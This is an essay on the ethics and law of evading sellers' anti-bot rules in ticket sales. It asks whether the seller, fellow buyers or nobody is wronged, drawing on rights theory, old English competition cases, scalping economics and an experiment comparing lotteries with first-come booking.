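# Who Is Wronged When a Buyer Breaks a Seller's Anti-Bot Rules

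## Anti-bot rules and what it means to wrong someone

Anti-bot rules are the rules and technical controls that online sellers use to limit automated buying. Sellers rely on them most when demand exceeds supply, as with concert tickets, seats on holiday trains or a small release of shoes. A bot here is a program that loads the pages, fills in the forms and pays, usually faster than a person could. Some people run bots to resell what they buy, and others to buy things for themselves. Ordinary shoppers can now also use an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to browse, book or buy on their instructions.

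When a buyer gets round a seller's anti-bot rules and obtains the item, people usually call it unfair. OWASP's *OAT-005 Scalping*, an entry in a security organisation's catalogue of automated threats, defines scalping as obtaining scarce or preferred goods "by unfair methods". It is harder to say who has been treated unfairly. The seller may have a complaint because the buyer ignored its rules, and so may the people who wanted the same item and obeyed them. It is also possible that nobody has a complaint, and that the act was wrong, if it was wrong at all, without wronging anyone in particular.

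### A sale of 100 tickets

Suppose a concert hall puts 100 tickets on sale online at one fixed price. A thousand people want one ticket each. The sale page bans automation, so buyers must go through the sale by hand. One buyer runs software that gets around the ban. He gets a ticket, pays the full price and goes to the concert. The other 99 tickets go to people who followed the rule, and 900 people get nothing.

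The 999 others are his fellow buyers, people trying to get the same good from the same seller under the same rules. He gets his ticket by breaking a rule, but the case leaves out much of what makes people angry about ticket bots, since he does not buy in bulk or resell at four times the price. The hall sells every seat at its asking price, and 900 people would have gone without a ticket whatever he did, which matters a good deal to anyone who thinks he wrongs nobody.

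### What the controls regulate

Sellers use several tools, which regulate different things. A CAPTCHA is a small test to tell people from programs, so it regulates who may enter. A rate limit regulates speed by capping the number of requests that one visitor or account can send in a given time. A virtual waiting room is a holding page from which the seller lets visitors into the sale a few at a time, in some order. The terms of service are the seller's conditions for using the site, such as one account per person, no more than four tickets, and no automated buying. A buyer can break these terms without meeting any technical obstacle.

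Waiting rooms vary in how they order buyers, more than buyers tend to realise. *Queueing methods*, a documentation page from the widely used web service Cloudflare, describes two settings. The "first in, first out" setting admits visitors in order of arrival, and Cloudflare recommends it to sellers who want to reward those who came early. The random setting picks from everyone waiting, and Cloudflare recommends it for distributing goods more equitably. Some sellers mix the two. BAM Ticketing's *What is a pre-queue* describes a scheme in which everyone already waiting when the sale opens gets a random place, and later arrivals line up behind them in order of arrival.

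The ticket seller Skiddle defends the random draw as fairer than a pure race. According to *Why am I given a random queue position*, one second can move a person in such a race from the front of the queue to position 10,000 or beyond, so the race favours people with fast connections, people who are free at the exact minute, and bots. The ticket company AXS tells customers in *What's a Waiting Room* that its waiting room is not a queue, that arriving 30 minutes early is no better than arriving one minute early, and that a place in the room does not guarantee a ticket. Ticketmaster tells fans that nobody can skip its queue, though it also offers fan-club members a "boost" for some events.

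So what a fellow buyer stands to lose depends on the design of the sale. If the seller rewards waiting, she may lose a place she earned by turning up early. In a random draw, turning up early earns her nothing, and she has the same chance as everyone else. The seller doesn't promise her a ticket under any design.

### Allocation rules and seller-protecting rules

An allocation rule is an anti-bot rule that helps decide which buyers get a scarce good, or in what order, such as a limit of one ticket per person. A seller-protecting rule is an anti-bot rule that serves the seller's own interests, such as protecting its advertising income, security or servers. For example, a shop that sells unlimited copies of an e-book may cap automated requests to keep its site from crashing, and this cap does not affect who gets the book.

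A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the seller dropping the rule. It is an allocation rule if different people would then get the tickets, and a seller-protecting rule if the seller would then be worse off. Many rules meet both conditions. According to TryBooking's *Waiting Room*, controlled admission protects the site from outages and booking errors. This benefits the seller, but it also affects allocation, because a crashed checkout determines which buyers miss out. Universe, a ticketing service, explains in its help pages that its queue both keeps demand from overwhelming the service and gives everyone "a fair shot" at the tickets.

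Ticketmaster explains its queue differently to event organisers and to fans. In *A proven virtual waiting room built to handle scale and convert demand*, written for organisers, Ticketmaster promises to keep bots out and give priority to fans, but also to admit people at a rate that minimises checkout errors and "maximizes sell-through". On its blog for fans, it describes the queue as a way to get more tickets to fans and fewer to bots. These explanations are consistent, since one queue can do all of this. But both pages are marketing, and advertising fairness to fans does not show that a buyer who breaks the rule owes those fans anything.

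The ban on automation in the ticket case is one of these mixed rules. It reduces the load on the hall's servers, and it stops software from taking tickets ahead of people who click by hand. (The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, explains that the US statute on ticket bots, the BOTS Act of 2016, covers controls that enforce posted purchase limits or posted order rules.) The case is hard because the ban serves both purposes. If it protected only the servers, it would have little to do with fellow buyers.

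### Duties owed to someone

Even if a buyer ought not to have broken a seller's anti-bot rule, it does not follow that he wronged anybody. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, starts from a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. Whoever breaks that promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie, because the duty was owed to her. Philosophers call this a directed duty. Other duties are not owed to anyone in particular. Jonker takes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: most people think it wrong to cut down a redwood just for fun, even though doing so breaks no duty to any particular person. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, draws the same distinction between a wrong "period" and a wronging. Using software in a sale that forbids it could wrong someone, as breaking the promise does, or it could be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, like cutting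 down the redwood.

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied the standard vocabulary for directed duties, in which each claim is paired with a duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* words it, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The claim and the duty are the same relation, so an employee's claim to her wages is her employer's duty to her to pay them. In the ticket case, anyone who thinks that fellow buyers have a claim against the rule-breaker therefore has to find a duty that he owes to them, because his duty to the hall is not enough.

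Hohfeld distinguished claims from privileges. A person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it. In the encyclopedia's example, she may pick up a shell on a beach, but she has no ground for complaint if somebody else gets there first, because nobody had a duty to leave it for her. Each of the 1,000 buyers has at least this kind of privilege, the freedom to try for a ticket under the hall's rules. That freedom alone gives no buyer a claim to have the others hold back, so if a fellow buyer has a complaint when the software wins, it must rest on something more.

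Harming someone means setting back their interests, while wronging them, on the usual view, means breaking a duty owed to them. Either can happen without the other. A buyer who clicks by hand half a second sooner and takes the last ticket harms the next person in line but does not wrong her. Someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle without asking and returns it clean before the neighbour notices has wronged the neighbour but done no significant harm. When a buyer breaks a hall's rule against bots, the harm and the wrong may well fall on different people. The hall may be wronged but unharmed, since it got its full price, and another buyer may be harmed but not wronged.

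### Control or interest

Two old theories of what a right does for the person who has it offer ways to tell to whom a duty is owed.

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, described the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". For example, a promisee has a right because she can release the promisor from the duty to keep the promise. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests. Joseph Raz's version is the most widely cited, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, a person has a right when, other things equal, some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to hold someone else to a duty.

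The will and interest theories usually agree about a promise, since the promisee both controls the duty and benefits from it. In the ticket case they can disagree. The hall can lift the ban for everyone or for a single customer. eBay keeps the same kind of control over its 2026 ban on AI buying agents. Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reports that the ban does not apply to agents with eBay's prior permission. None of the 999 fellow buyers can lift the hall's ban, and if one of them tells the rule-breaker to go ahead, he is still bound by it. On the will theory, then, the claim seems to belong to the hall. But in so far as the ban is an allocation rule, it benefits people buying by hand, so on the interest theory they may have a claim too, alongside the hall, which has an interest in protecting its servers.

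Neither result is as firm as it looks. For the will theory, a queue on a pavement shows why. A person in the queue can let a stranger in ahead of her, but she can give up only her own priority over the stranger, not that of the people behind her. If an online sale were like this, the rule-breaker might owe 999 separate duties, each of which only one of the fellow buyers could release. A will theorist can accept that. She still needs an argument that the duties exist, but the hall's power to lift its own ban doesn't rule them out.

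The interest theory has the opposite trouble, because benefiting from a duty is often not enough for a claim. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who badly needs the lottery to pay out on his wife's winning ticket. The right to the money is hers, and he is only a third-party beneficiary, someone outside the arrangement who gains if others keep to it. (Lawyers use the term more narrowly, for an outsider who may enforce a contract because the parties made it for her benefit.) Fellow buyers might likewise be only third-party beneficiaries of the ban. Raz's formula also requires an interest to be weighty enough to justify a duty. Wanting to see a concert is a weak reason for restricting what 999 other people may do. An interest in buying under the same conditions as everyone else seems more promising, but someone would have to show why it is weighty enough.

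A right may also be justified by the interests of people other than its holder. Raz thinks a journalist's right to protect his sources is justified by the public's interest in an independent press. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to justify the right, so the example fits Raz's definition badly. Whoever is right about the definition, the hall's position could be similar. It might hold a claim against automated buyers largely because buyers in general are better off when it does.

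Philosophers have long argued over the two theories, and both have known defects. The will theory has difficulty explaining rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and the rights of infants, who control no one's duties. It would be unwise to make a conclusion about the ticket case depend on which theory is correct.

### Three marks of a claim-holder

A more practical approach is to look at what people do before and after someone breaks a duty. Darwall lists what a promisee can do that a bystander cannot: release the promisor, insist on performance, claim an apology if the promise is broken, and forgive. Lists like this suggest three tests: who can waive the duty, who has standing to complain on their own behalf, and who should receive the apology or redress. Jonker gives counterexamples to the first two and defends the third.

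The will theory identifies the person to whom a duty is owed by their power to waive it, that is, to release someone from it. In the ticket case this favours the hall, which can lift its ban on bots. Jonker shows that this test can mislead in both directions. A person cannot waive the duty not to enslave her, yet anyone who enslaves her surely wrongs her. He also imagines a rule that nobody may search a home without a judge's consent. The judge can permit the search, but if the duty is owed to anyone, it is owed to the resident, for whose sake the law gave the judge that power. A fellow buyer could argue that the hall is like the judge and holds the power to lift the ban for the sake of people who buy by hand. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a judge has no business interest in the search, while the hall may lift its ban for any commercial reason.

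The phrase "standing to complain" needs the qualifier "on their own behalf", because almost anyone can complain. If a celebrity is violent towards his partner, the public may blame him without overstepping. Someone who constantly breaks her own promises may be in no position to blame a friend for breaking one to her, although he still owed it to her to keep it. So whether someone is in a position to blame shows little about whether she was wronged. The person wronged can say "you did this to me", and not only "you shouldn't have done this". Joel Feinberg illustrated this with a five-dollar debt to Jones. Any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim it as his own. Jonker finds this correct but not very informative, since it presupposes that the debt is owed to Jones.

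Readers' comments under the FTC's explanation of the BOTS Act contain both kinds of complaint. In October 2017 one reader wrote that she and other fans had been shut out of a concert one minute after the sale opened, and asked whether the agency could help her get tickets. Another wrote that $75 tickets were on resale sites for $300 or more, and that this was wrong. Someone who never wanted a ticket could make the second complaint, whereas the first reader was complaining about what had happened to her and seeking a remedy. Her comment shows how losing buyers see the matter, but it doesn't establish that the bot's owner broke a duty to her, because a person can sincerely feel wronged when she has only been unlucky.

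Jonker himself prefers to identify who was wronged by asking who is due apology and redress. On his Repair Theory, when someone breaks a duty, the person it was owed to is the one who should receive apology and redress, and the one who can forgive. Even a sincere apology fails as an apology if it goes to the wrong person. The theory also gives a way to count wrongs. When a president apologises to his wife, to an intern and to the whole country over one affair, he does so because he failed each of them in a different way. In the ticket sale, if the rule-breaker wrote the hall a frank letter of apology and the hall accepted it, would he still owe an apology to the person who just missed out? Anyone who thinks so should be able to say what he would be apologising for. It can't only be that he got the ticket and the other person didn't, since that is also true of the 99 lucky people who bought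 by hand.

### Wrongs without claims

Nicolas Cornell's 2025 book attacks the usual definition of wronging, which holds that a person is wronged only when someone violates one of her rights. Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, lists Blackstone, Holmes and Darwall among the definition's supporters. In one of Cornell's examples, which Sandy Steel recounts in a review for Jotwell, a man falsely tells a customer that a closed bridge is open again. A colleague overhears, and later that day, during an asthma attack, she drives to the bridge on the way to hospital. Cornell thinks that the liar violated none of the colleague's rights, since he could not have foreseen that the lie would affect her. But Cornell also thinks that the liar wronged her, because he owes her an apology.

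If Cornell is right, a fellow buyer may not need to show that she was owed a duty. It might be enough that the rule-breaker did wrong by disobeying the hall and that the buyer was worse off as a result. Scott Hershovitz, in an earlier review for Jotwell, reports that Cornell would use the will theory to explain rights and the interest theory to explain wrongs. In the ticket case, the hall could then hold the right while the fellow buyers were among those wronged.

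Hershovitz is not persuaded, and his worry applies to the ticket case too. If being injured by a wrongful act is enough to make someone wronged, it is hard to limit who counts. Suppose a disappointed fan snaps at her brother that evening. Hardly anyone would say that the rule-breaker has wronged the brother. The ticket case also differs from Cornell's example, which depends on the liar having no idea that his colleague would rely on him. The rule-breaker knows that other people want the same tickets, so ignorance does not prevent him from owing them an ordinary duty, though whether he does owe them one is still in question.

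### The possible answers

Five answers are open, each with something to be said for it.

- The seller only. The hall made the rule, can lift it, and is the party with whom the rule-breaker dealt. Fellow buyers gain from the ban as the husband gains from his wife's lottery ticket.
- Fellow buyers only. The hall sold its seat at its price and has nothing to complain of, while the people who obeyed the ban were the ones it was there to protect.
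- Both. The rule-breaker owed one duty to the hall and another to the people buying by hand, and making peace with the hall would settle only the first.
- Nobody. Either there was no duty to obey the ban, or there was one and it was like the duty to leave the redwood standing.
- Fellow buyers, but against the seller. The hall announced a sale without automation and let people arrange their morning around it. If it then failed to run the sale that way, their complaint is with the hall, whatever the hall's own complaint against the man with the software.

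## The argument that losing to a bot wrongs nobody

How much other buyers lose to the man with the software depends on how the hall allocates its tickets. Each of them may lose a tiny part of their chance at a ticket, one of them may lose a whole ticket, or nobody may lose a ticket. The view that he wrongs nobody is most tempting where the loss is smallest, so it helps to work out the losses before judging it.

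### What the other buyers lose

Suppose the hall holds a lottery for 100 tickets among the 1,000 people who want one, so each has a 10% chance. If one man guarantees himself a ticket, 99 remain for the other 999 people, and each of their chances falls to about 9.91%, a loss of about 0.09 of a percentage point. Together they lose 0.9 of a ticket, which is exactly what the man gained when his own chance rose from 10% to certainty. If going to the concert were worth $100 to each person on top of the ticket price, each of the 999 would lose about nine cents, or $90 in total.

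Whether anyone could identify the person who missed out depends on how the hall runs the draw. Some systems give every buyer a random place and serve them in that order. Nine times in ten, the man's own place would have been after 100th, and by going to the front he pushes out whoever held place 100. One time in ten, he would have got a ticket anyway, and nobody misses out because of him. Other systems pick names one by one from the pool. If he had been in that pool like everyone else, the draw would have been a different one, and there may be no fact about who would have won his seat.

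Now suppose the hall serves people in order of arrival. The man arrives 500th, but his software puts him at the front, and everyone who was ahead of him moves back one place. The person who was 100th is now 101st, and she is the only one who loses a ticket. The 99 people ahead of her still get tickets, with a slightly worse choice of seats. The people who were 101st to 499th would not have got tickets anyway, and those who arrived after the man keep their places.

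If the man had arrived 40th, he would have got a ticket anyway, so his jump to the front would not have deprived anyone else of one. The 39 people ahead of him would each have dropped a place. Some of them might have ended up further from the stage if the hall had numbered seats, but if it was standing room only, they would have lost a few seconds.

Suppose two buyers break the rule and jump to the front from somewhere behind 100th place. The buyers who were 99th and 100th now miss out. If one rule-breaker had held back, the 99th buyer would have got her ticket, but the 100th still would not. So each rule-breaker can truthfully tell the 100th buyer that his own restraint would not have helped her. With 50 rule-breakers, 50 people lose their tickets, but each rule-breaker alone makes a difference only to the buyer who was 51st. In a lottery, guaranteeing tickets to 50 rule-breakers would cut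 everyone else's chance from 10% to about 5.3%.

People who are angry about bots often picture a particular victim who can say "that was my seat". These sums suggest that whether such a victim exists is a poor guide to whether the man did wrong. Her existence depends on how the hall orders buyers, the man's place in the line and how many others did what he did, and he may know none of this when he presses the button.

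Finding her would not settle the matter either, because someone who loses to a faster human buyer is just as easy to find and has no complaint. People can also be wronged without noticing a loss. A bank clerk who takes nine cents from each of 999 accounts wrongs all 999 customers. The fans in the lottery also lose nine cents each, on average, but the bank's customers owned their money. Whether the man wrongs the fans depends on what they were entitled to, and the argument that he wrongs nobody begins there.

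### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises.

1. No fellow buyer owned a ticket, or had a right to be sold one.
2. Every sale of a scarce ticket displaces someone.
3. A loss through competition is not in itself a wrong.
4. The ban on software is the hall's own rule, and it may lack moral authority.

If all four are true, the argument runs, the man who wins with software wrongs nobody.

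It is hard to deny that the fellow buyers owned nothing. Even the person who was 100th in line had good reason to expect a ticket but no right to one. But a person with no right to a thing can still have a right to be left free to try for it. A job applicant, for example, has no right to the job, but a rival who steals her application from the post wrongs her, even if the firm would never have hired her. So the premise that the buyers owned nothing rules out the complaint "he took my ticket", but it does not rule out the complaint that he interfered with a fair attempt to get one.

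The premise about displacement is just as hard to deny, since the 99 people who bought by hand displaced others too. But that premise is about outcomes, and a woman who objects to the software is objecting to how the man got ahead of her, even if he might also have displaced her by buying quickly by hand.

The premise about competition applies beyond ticket sales. A baker who opens across the road from another baker may ruin him without wronging him. Applicants, athletes and bidders routinely set back one another's interests, often on purpose. The premise needs the words "in itself" because hardly anyone thinks that competition excuses arson or fraud. It is true as it stands, but it leaves open which methods a competitor may use.

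The last premise is meant to close that gap. If the only thing wrong with the man's means is that the hall forbade them, and the hall's ban has no authority over him, then he competed like everyone else. The hall's authority is open to doubt because the hall may have written its terms to suit itself, he probably never read them, and a court might not enforce them. The next section examines these doubts.

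Even if the hall's rule binds the buyer, he may owe obedience only to the hall. The premise about authority is therefore needed to show that he doesn't wrong the hall, but not to show that he doesn't wrong other buyers. Even if the rule doesn't bind him, some ways of getting a ticket are still wrong, such as threatening the person in front, which would be wrong if the hall had no rules at all.

Someone can also accept the whole argument and still think that the man acted badly. Burkett (2025), in *The Questionable Ethics of “Reselling”*, starts from the premise that having a right to do something does not make it right. A person is free to skip visiting a sick relative, for example, but still ought to go. Burkett objects that people who buy up trading cards in bulk take more than their fair share of a limited supply, and he asks, following Kant, why they should get to be the exception.

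The man with the software takes only one ticket, so he has not taken more than his share, but we can still ask whether he can justify making an exception of himself. His software works because most people click by hand. If all 1,000 buyers ran the same program, his chance of getting a ticket would fall back to roughly one in ten. But a person who cannot justify making an exception of himself may be at fault without having wronged anyone in particular, like someone who cuts down a redwood for fun. The duty not to cut in line raises the question of whether he also wrongs the buyers who chose not to use software.

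### Shipping lines, ducks and bootleg records

Common-law judges have long had to decide when someone who loses to a competitor has a legal claim. Two old English cases cover much of this question.

In April 1884 a group of shipowners trading between China and England formed a "conference", an agreement on freight rates. As The Spectator reported during the litigation, the Mogul Steamship Company was a member at first, but the others shut it out in 1885. According to LawTeacher's case summary, *Mogul Steamship Co v McGregor* (2019), the members sent extra ships to the port where Mogul went for cargo and cut their rates so low that Mogul could not make a profit. They also threatened to dismiss any agent who loaded Mogul's ships. Mogul sued for damages.

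Mogul lost. In the Court of Appeal's 1889 decision, *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co*, Lord Justice Bowen said that a trader may not use fraud or misrepresentation against a rival, intimidate, obstruct or molest him, or deliberately bring about a violation of his rights. Bowen found that the conference had done none of these things and that its members had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". The House of Lords agreed in 1891, in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, and held that the agreement gave Mogul no right to sue. A majority also thought that the members could not have enforced their agreement against one another, but this did not help Mogul.

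Competition statutes would now forbid a cartel like this one, but the common-law point still holds. The shipowners intended to take the whole trade for themselves, and they did Mogul far more damage than anyone suffers by missing a concert, but that damage alone gave Mogul no claim.

In the older case, *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Samuel Keeble made good money from a decoy pond, which is a pond fitted out to attract and trap wild ducks. On two occasions his neighbour Hickeringill fired guns from his own land to frighten the birds away. Keeble sued and won. The case is useful here because the court rejected two objections. Hickeringill's side argued that Keeble did not own the ducks, since they were wild, and that he had not stated how many he had lost. Chief Justice Holt answered that the ducks were in Keeble's pond and so in his possession, which was enough, and that Keeble didn't have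 to give a number because nobody could have counted them.

Holt explained the limit with an example about schools. If one man keeps a school, another may open a second school in the same place and draw the pupils away. The first schoolmaster suffers *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal wrong. But the newcomer "must not shoot guns at the scholars of the other school" to scare them off. The first school loses its pupils either way, but the schoolmaster has a claim only if the newcomer scared them off with guns.

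Holt's two answers weaken the argument that the man with the software wrongs nobody. The other buyers did not own the tickets, and in a lottery none of them can show that she would have won one. But Keeble was in much the same position with the ducks, and he still had a claim.

Unlike the fans, Keeble had a pond. Another report of *Keeble* records that Holt described duck-catching as a trade that Keeble carried on "upon his own ground". A fan waiting on the hall's website is not on her own ground, and she has built nothing that the software damages. In the House of Lords' *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007), Lord Hoffmann suggested that the shooting may have been unlawful as a nuisance, the legal wrong of disturbing a neighbour's use of land. He also denied that any single principle lay behind the kinds of misconduct on Bowen's list. So it would be a stretch to infer from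 *Keeble* that anyone who spoils another person's chances by improper means has wronged her.

Another case from Hoffmann's speech is closer to a sale. In the eighteenth century, the master of a British ship, the Othello, used his cannon off the coast of West Africa to drive away a canoe that was coming to trade with a rival ship. The rival could sue, although the people in the canoe had no duty to trade with anyone. English courts developed a claim for causing loss by unlawful means from cases like this. The defendant must act unlawfully against a third party in a way that interferes with that party's freedom to deal with the claimant, and must intend to cause the claimant loss.

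The UK Supreme Court kept these limits in *Secretary of State for Health v Servier Laboratories Ltd* (2021). The judgment quotes Lord Lindley's 1901 rule that when someone wrongfully interferes with a person's freedom to deal with others, usually only the person directly affected can sue. It also discusses a dispute over bootleg recordings of Elvis Presley's concerts. The bootlegger acted unlawfully towards Presley. RCA, the record company with the exclusive right to exploit Presley's recordings, lost business but had no claim, because the bootlegger had not stopped Presley from performing his contract with RCA.

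By that reasoning, the hall is in Presley's position and the fellow buyers are in RCA's. The man broke the hall's rule, and the hall stayed free to sell the other 99 seats to whomever it liked. Software that jammed the checkout so nobody else could buy would be more like the cannon, but this man jammed nothing. He also differs from the shipowners in the conference, who won without doing anything unlawful to Mogul. He is somewhere between them and Hickeringill, and which he is closer to depends on what kind of wrong it is to break the hall's ban.

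The legal cases cannot settle the moral question, partly because courts limit claims for practical reasons. Lindley said it would be "practically impossible and highly inconvenient" to compensate everyone who suffers from such wrongs. Inconvenience is a good reason to keep 999 fans out of court, but the man may still owe them an apology.

### Moving tickets to those who value them more

Economists often ask whether ticket bots do any harm overall. If 1,000 people want 100 seats at the hall's price, the price is lower than it could be. A lottery or a race then gives some seats to people who only mildly want to go. Resale moves those seats to people who would pay more for them.

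Suppose a ticket costs $50. Ann would pay up to $60 for it and Bea up to $200. If Ann wins it in a lottery and goes to the concert, she is $10 better off and Bea gets nothing. If a scalper gets the ticket first and sells it to Bea for $150, he makes $100 and Bea is $50 better off. Ann loses her $10 gain, but the total gain rises from $10 to $150.

UNC School of Law's *Scalper Bots*, a comment on proposed federal legislation, reports that scalpers' defenders also argue that brokers pay for tickets long before the show, so the artist and the venue get their money even if it flops. That may matter to a band that struggles to fill a room, but a hall with ten people for every seat doesn't need that protection.

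The sums about Ann and Bea are correct, but they support resale rather than the use of bots. If Ann had won the ticket and sold it to Bea for $150 herself, the total gain would also have been $150. Bea would still have had the seat, and Ann would have received the $100 that went to the scalper. The bot only changed who received the profit. The defence also does little to justify what the man in the ticket case did, since he used his ticket himself instead of reselling it. Perhaps people who take the trouble to run software want tickets more than average, but many people who want them badly cannot run it.

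Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of how much someone wants a thing. If Bea is rich, $200 may mean less to her than $60 means to Ann. Some artists set prices low for this reason. In *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?*, Courty describes artists who want fans to be able to attend whatever their income, and he treats the low price as part of a "gift exchange" between artist and fans. He calls it the "fair price ticketing curse" when an artist sets a low price but fans do not benefit because bots and resellers collect the difference. Courty, an economist, does not oppose resale. He points out that a ticket-holder who falls ill ought to be able to pass her ticket on, and that most artists do not want low prices.

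He proposes that artists who do want them sell by lottery, with a name on each ticket and an identity check at the door. Someone who cannot go returns the ticket to the seller, who resells it at face value or less to a randomly chosen fan who lost the first draw. The random choice prevents a side payment between the two fans. Artists who prefer market prices would charge them and allow resale for profit, and fans would know in advance which kind of ticket they were buying.

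Courty's account answers the claim that underpricing is just a mistake for the market to correct. It also explains why an artist might have a complaint against scalpers, who divert a gift she meant for someone else. It offers less support for a complaint by the fans. If a stranger tricks a woman into giving him a bicycle she meant for her nephew, she has a clear complaint, while the nephew is disappointed about a bicycle that was never his. Courty calls ticket resale a "victimless crime" when explaining why laws against it are hard to enforce, although on his account fans lose what the artist meant them to have.

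### An experiment with free appointments

The economists' defence is weakest where the seller charges nothing. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) studies public offices that give out appointments online for visas, passports and driving licences. Scalpers book the free slots and sell them. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Black market for appointments* (2021), describes German consulates in the Middle East after the Syrian civil war began, where asylum seekers paid as much as $500 for a slot. These sales are hard to defend as a helpful correction of the price, because the office meant access not to depend on money. Unsold bookings also left some appointments empty while applicants waited.

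The researchers compared two ways of giving out slots. Under first come, first served, the fastest booker wins. Under their alternative, the office collects applications for a period such as a day and then draws names at random, and a slot won under one name cannot be transferred to another. Speed then gives a scalper no advantage. Applying through him gives a person the same chance as applying directly, so nobody has a reason to pay him.

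The 2019 working paper by Hakimov and colleagues describes a laboratory test with 240 participants at a university in Berlin. They played in 40 groups, each with one scalper and five appointment seekers. Every round had four slots and either three or five active seekers. Each active seeker learned what a slot was worth to her that round, a random value from 50 to 100 points. The scalper could stay out, or pay 150 points to enter and set a price for his service. Under first come, first served, he could book all four slots, but any he did not sell went to waste. Under the lottery, he could submit up to ten million applications, but fake names won him nothing he could sell. Each group played 40 rounds in blocks of five, with two blocks for each combination of system and demand. The averages reported here are from the second block of each combination.

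| System | Active seekers for 4 slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's profit | Seekers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | about −20 | 55 |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

(Profits are in points per round and count scalpers who stayed out as earning zero. Payoffs are in points per seeker who could have got a slot, which means four people when five were active.)

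With five active seekers, scalpers made money only under first come, first served, and seekers did far worse there than in the lottery. About 90% of the appointment slots reached seekers under either system, so seekers did worse mainly because they had to pay for slots that the lottery gave them free.

The results also gave some support to the economists' defence, because slots under first come, first served tended to go to people who valued them more. The researchers ranked the five seekers in each round from 1, for the highest value, to 5. In rounds where all four slots reached seekers, the winners' average rank was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 in the lottery. Chance would give 3. In rounds where only three slots reached seekers, the gap was wider, at 2.41 against 3.03.

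This benefit can be roughly estimated. With five active seekers, the scalper's profit and the seekers' payoffs add up to about 171 points a round under first come, first served, and about 253 under the lottery. Most of that gap comes from the 150 points that scalpers paid to enter, a figure the researchers chose, so the gap deserves little weight. Without the entry cost, the totals are almost level, at about 289 and 284. The better matching was worth a few points a round at most, while the seekers as a group were 128 points worse off.

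The participants played for small sums, at two cents a point, and every seeker started each block with the same number of points. Outside the laboratory, rich applicants can outbid poor ones, which makes the matching argument even weaker for visas and hospital appointments. The lottery also suits some goods better than others. As the American Economic Association notes, it depends on identity checks, which are a burden at big concerts and sporting events. FIFA allocated World Cup tickets by lottery in 2018, and scalping continued.

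Some seekers behaved as if they resented the scalpers. When five were active under first come, first served, they refused to buy in 24% of the cases where the price was below what the slot was worth to them, giving up 16 points on average. Hakimov and colleagues think the seekers may have wanted to punish the scalper or drive him out, though some may just have hoped he would leave a slot free.

Yet the scalpers in the laboratory broke no rule. The instructions allowed them to book every slot and use fake names, and everybody knew it. The seekers lost nearly half of what the lottery would have given them, but if they had a complaint, it was about the design of the game. At a real consulate that forbids such bookings, an applicant could lose just as much and also have a complaint against the scalper, if he owed it to her to obey the rule.

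A loss in a sale is thus a wrong to the loser only if the winner's means broke a duty owed to her. Hickeringill broke such a duty by firing his guns, but the conference broke none by offering cheap freight. Nicolas Cornell would reject this condition because he thinks people can be wronged without a breach of any duty owed to them, but even on his view the winner must have wronged somebody. In the ticket case, the only thing wrong with the man's means is that the hall had forbidden them, so whether he wronged the loser depends largely on what the hall's ban required of him and to whom he owed it.

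## The seller's claim under its terms, and whether buyers share it

The hall can object to the man's software both because it controls its own site and because he agreed to its terms. People tend to treat these grounds as one, but an argument that defeats one may not defeat the other.

### How the hall gets a claim

The hall owns or rents the servers that run its sale, and it may decide who uses them and on what conditions, within the limits of discrimination law. Within those limits, nobody has a right to enter, so the hall may open its sale only to people who buy by hand. Anyone else who enters is using the hall's property without permission, even if he has promised nothing. Similarly, a shopkeeper can complain when a customer walks a dog past a sign forbidding dogs, even though the customer never promised to keep the dog out.

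Ticketmaster words much of its ban as conditions on a copyright licence. An earlier version of its *Terms of Use* licenses visitors to view the site on condition that they do not use automated software to buy tickets, reload a ticketing page more than once in three seconds, or request more than 1,000 pages in a day. A visitor who breaks a condition exceeds the licence and, according to Ticketmaster, infringes its copyright.

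American courts may not go that far against an ordinary customer. In a memo on Ticketmaster's suit against a broker accused of using bots to buy tickets to *Hamilton*, Simpson Thacher (2018), a law firm, notes that the broker's whole business relied on breaking the terms. The court distinguished it from individuals who visit a site now and then, who would not generally be liable. The man with one ticket looks more like those individuals. He may have little to fear from copyright law, but he still used the hall's site in a way he knew it had forbidden. (Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, over a shopping agent, rests on the same kind of control.)

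The hall's other claim is that the man broke a promise not to use software. He made that promise if he ticked a box next to the words "I agree to the terms" when he opened his account, an arrangement lawyers call clickwrap. In a weaker arrangement, called browsewrap, the seller posts its terms behind a link and treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed. The earlier Ticketmaster terms are worded as browsewrap, since a person agrees to them "by visiting or using" the site.

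American courts usually enforce clickwrap but are wary of browsewrap. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued after the bookseller cancelled his order for tablets because demand was too high. Barnes & Noble relied on an arbitration clause in its terms, which were linked at the bottom of every page of its website. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce the clause. It held that a visible link was not enough when nothing had prompted the customer to read or agree to the terms.

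But a buyer who knows the terms has a weaker excuse. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio sent a program to search Register.com's database every day and argued that it had not agreed to the terms because they appeared only after each search. Judge Leval compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the sign with the price only on his way out. He might owe nothing for the first apple, but he can't come back for more every day and keep saying that he saw the sign too late.

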